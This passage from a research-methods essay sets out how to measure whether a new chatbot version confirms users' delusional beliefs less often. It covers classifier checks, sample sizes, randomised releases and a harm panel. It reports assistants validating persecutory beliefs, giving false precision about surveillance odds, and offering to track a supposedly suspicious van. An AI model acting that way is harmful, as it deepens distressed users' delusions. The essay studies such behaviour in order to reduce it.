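That definition covers only persecution. Of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, only three felt watched, while nine had pseudoscientific theories and nine discussed whether AI is sentient. The researcher should therefore write similar definitions for other beliefs or present the work as a study of persecution alone.

Two people then code 200 of the consented conversations separately. If their kappa stays below 0.6 after three rounds of revision, the study should stop, because nobody could tell whether a classifier was right. Participants can choose just the conversations in which the belief comes up, perhaps three of the man's 41, because this step doesn't require complete histories.

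### Looking for missed variants

In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the most common way an assistant could distort someone's beliefs was by validating them. The second was false precision, in which the assistant gave unwarranted detail about things it couldn't know. A few conversations used tarot readings instead. People who complain about a chatbot will probably remember it saying "you're right". But a reply that tells a user there is an 87% chance he is under surveillance doesn't quite agree with him, so coders could easily miss it unless their definition mentions such replies.

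To find variants like these, the researcher asks the developer for cluster summaries of conversations in which users say they are being watched. The developer should run the tool on conversations with the old version and with a small early release of the new one, because the new model may respond in new ways. For example, it might never agree that the van is suspicious but offer to keep a log of its movements.

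The researcher needs only the descriptions of the groups, without their sizes or any transcripts. If the researcher finds a common variant in the descriptions and the coders can't agree whether it counts, the study should pause until they agree. If the researcher finds nothing new, the count can go ahead, although the descriptions may omit rare variants that fell below the aggregation threshold.

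### Testing the classifier on both versions

A classifier can look accurate because its designers tested it on too few examples. For each of their questions, Shao and colleagues compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they revised its instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

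A classifier error rate that differs between the versions is especially misleading. Suppose the old version confirms beliefs bluntly and the classifier catches 80% of these replies, while the new version confirms them by hinting and the classifier catches 56%. The number of confirmed flags would then fall by 30% even if both versions confirmed beliefs equally often.

To check for this, the researcher takes conversations only from consenting users who express such beliefs and has each version write the next reply. Two people label the replies without knowing which version wrote them, and continue until they have found 100 confirmations from each version. If the classifier catches about 80% of each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. If the gap is larger than that, the researcher should pause the study until someone improves the classifier. A gap of ten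 points could still go undetected and make confirmations appear to fall by one-eighth, so a small measured change would be weak evidence of a real one.

### How many conversations the comparison needs

Suppose the old version confirms delusional beliefs in 0.10% of conversations. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.07% at the usual 5% significance level. The formula for comparing two rates gives

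*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.0010 × 0.9990 + 0.0007 × 0.9993) / (0.0010 − 0.0007)² ≈ 148,000

conversations per version, or 296,000 in total. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The sample would contain about 148 cases from the old version and 104 from the new one. Detecting a fall to only 0.09% would take about 1.5 million conversations per version.

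The Stanford team's sample of 249,834 conversations was large for an outside study but would have been too small for this one. An even split between two versions would have given a 73% chance of detecting the fall, assuming every conversation was independent.

Conversations by the same person are not independent, and the earlier correction for this, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, works only if every user has the same number of them. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes this assumption. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, uses a version for groups of unequal size:

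1 + ρ((*cv*² + 1)*m* − 1),

where *m* is the average number of conversations per user, ρ is the correlation between one user's conversations, and *cv* is the standard deviation of the number of conversations per user divided by its average. If *m* is 4 and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3 when all users have four conversations each. If *cv* is 1.5, because a few people talk to the assistant all day, it rises to 2.2. With that multiplier, the Stanford sample's chance of detecting the fall would drop to about 41%.

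An imperfect classifier raises the number again. The last two rows of this table keep the multiplier of 2.2 and assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95% for both versions:

| Assumptions | Conversations per version |
|---|---:|
| Perfect labels, independent conversations | 148,000 |
| Four conversations from every user | 192,000 |
| An average of four, but very unequal numbers | 326,000 |
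| The same, with an imperfect classifier | 706,000 |
| The same, with people checking every flag | 407,000 |

Having people check the flagged conversations removes false alarms, which otherwise hide part of the difference between the versions. They would have to read about 960 conversations, but software would scan about 600,000 fewer. If the developer isn't permitted to let people read flagged conversations, the larger scan is the only choice.

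The developer could also avoid the correction for clustering by taking one conversation from each user. Far fewer conversations would then go through the classifier. But someone who chats once a month would count as much as the man with 41 conversations, so the result would be an average across users instead of a share of conversations.

### Comparing the versions in a staged release

The developer randomly assigns each user to one version. If it randomly assigned each conversation instead, the man might hear from the old version on day 9 that the van was suspicious and bring that belief to the new version on day 12. His later conversations, and any harm he came to, would then reflect both versions.

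*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) distinguishes the unit that experimenters randomise (here, the user) from the unit they analyse (the conversation). *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that when the two differ, treating conversations as independent makes the result look too certain. If the true variance were 2.2 times the variance calculated that way, the margin of error would be about a third too small.

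The delta method avoids this by calculating the variance from users. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of conversations user *i* has and *S*ᵢ the number in which the assistant confirms a delusional belief. The rate *r* is the sum of all *S*ᵢ divided by the sum of all *N*ᵢ, and its variance is approximately

Var(*S*ᵢ − *rN*ᵢ) / (*k* × *N̄*²),

where *k* is the number of users and *N̄* is their average number of conversations.

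With this formula, an outside researcher can calculate each version's rate and its margin of error from only six totals: the number of users and the sums of *S*ᵢ, *N*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ², *N*ᵢ² and *S*ᵢ*N*ᵢ. The company does not have to share any individual's records.

Suppose human reviewers agree with 326 flags from the old version and 228 from the new one, each from 407,000 conversations. After a correction for the classifier's sensitivity, the estimated rate falls by 0.030 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.009 to 0.051. That would be enough to conclude that the new version confirms delusional beliefs less often, but not whether the improvement is slight or large.

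Any of three problems should end the comparison early. If the two groups already had clearly different rates in the month before the release, the random assignment probably went wrong. If the developer updates either version partway through, the researcher has to start again. If a planned check at the halfway point shows that the new version is clearly worse, the developer should withdraw it.

The new version could also lower the rate by driving people away. If it contradicts the man so bluntly that he moves to another company's chatbot, his conversations disappear from the count while his beliefs stay the same. The developer should therefore report how many users in each group stopped using the assistant.

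### Measuring harm with a panel

The researcher needs a survey-linked panel to find out whether users come to harm. The developer invites users the classifier flagged in the month before the release, so neither version can influence who joins. Those who agree fill in a questionnaire about suspicion of others. The developer then assigns them a version at random, and they answer the same questions again after 12 weeks.

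With a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two scores, the change in one person's score has a standard deviation of about 6.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points between the versions, the panel needs

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 2 × 6.2² / 2² ≈ 151

people per version at the end. If a fifth of those invited agree and 39% of these finish, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the developer has to invite about 1,900 people per version. With 0.15% of users flagged, that takes a user base of 1.3 million per version. The count needs only about 100,000, so it's the panel that determines how large the release has to be.

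The panel could still fail to show a worthwhile benefit. In the earlier example, only 112 of the flagged panel's 300 members had delusions. If the new version helps only those members, an average difference of 2 points across the panel means an average difference of more than 5 points among them.

Because the developer assigns the versions at random, the researcher can estimate this effect from the survey answers and a record of each person's version, without any transcripts. Linking the answers to conversations would help explain *how* a version does harm, but it would intrude much more on people's privacy.

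If too few people join for about 300 to remain at the end, the researcher should cancel the panel, because it would ask distressed people intimate questions without producing a usable result. The researcher should also survey participants after four weeks, so that the developer can move everyone to the safer version if one group is clearly doing worse.

The panel compares the new version with the old one, so it can't show whether either is worse than having no assistant. The design also leaves out agent telemetry, which the researcher would need to count the complaints like the man's that the agent had sent.

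### A design without the developer's help

If the developer turns a researcher down, the researcher can still collect donated histories and survey the donors every month, starting well before the expected release. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, the researchers received chats without direct identifiers from the company that recruited the volunteers, and used the raw text only for processing, labelling and checking. Amani and colleagues labelled each donated history with a model from the company whose chatbot had produced it, so no company received conversations from a rival's product. This protects donors, but it also means that each company's model judges that company's own replies.

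WildChat would be a poor substitute for donors. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble Copilot's most frequent users, and that many of its later conversations are automated tasks with identical wording. WildChat also identifies people only by a hashed IP address.

This design can no longer answer the first question, whether the new version changed how often the assistant confirms delusional beliefs in ordinary use. Suppose 2,600 people donate, about as many as in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, and 0.30% of users receive a reply that confirms a delusional belief in four weeks. About eight donors would have received one, too few to compare versions even if donors were typical users.

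The researcher could send 500 consented conversations to both versions through the API and compare their replies. If the old version confirmed the belief in 30% and the new one in 20%, the difference would be too large to explain by chance. But an API test would miss the effects of the rest of the product. OpenAI, for example, moves some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models.

The design can still partly answer the second question. The surveys can show whether donors became more suspicious, isolated or sleepless after the assistant confirmed their beliefs, but not whether the assistant caused the change. If the product lets people choose a version, the researcher can also pay volunteers to use a randomly assigned one. Their survey scores would then show which version is more harmful, at least for people willing to take part.

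### Signs of a mismatch in a published claim

A reviewer can often spot a mismatch between a claim and its data without seeing the data, for example when a rate has no clear denominator. Anthropic announced that over half of Claude conversations in the Stanford study involved people delegating consequential tasks. The paper's figure is 56% of *assessable* conversations, which excludes the 34% of conversations with no actionable task, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. The paper's abstract makes the same mistake with another figure, giving 67% of "conversations" where the main text has 67% of "assessed conversations".

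A trend may also combine figures that measure different things. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations gives three figures for how much its replies to users with mental health problems improved. In recent traffic, the updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer undesired replies than the August 2025 version. Clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o. In an automated test on difficult conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, or by almost 90%. All three may be correct, but they differ in the comparison model, the conversations or the judge, so a chart combining them would be meaningless. Even a single study can define the same measure in two ways. Shao and colleagues rate how precisely users word requests, but they give the scale as 1 to 6 in one section and 1 to 5 in another, so readers can't be sure what the average of 2.74 means.

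The third sign is a causal claim based only on logs. OpenAI credits the 65% improvement to its model update, but it compared traffic from different periods, and the conversations may have changed, possibly in part because OpenAI rerouted sensitive ones. The automated test gave both versions the same conversations, which makes it more likely that the model did improve, but it doesn't show that the update caused the whole 65%. Sharma and colleagues were more careful about their rising trend and wrote beside the chart that the data didn't support attributing it to any model version.

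Causal verbs such as "reduces", "leads to" and "makes" need particular care. The Stanford paper's abstract says the study shows when working with AI "makes people more capable", but the study didn't test anyone's abilities. The paper also reports that users engage more as the stakes rise, based partly on average conversation length, which increases from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. High-stakes tasks may well take longer to discuss, but a longer conversation also gives Claude more evidence for labelling a task high-stakes.
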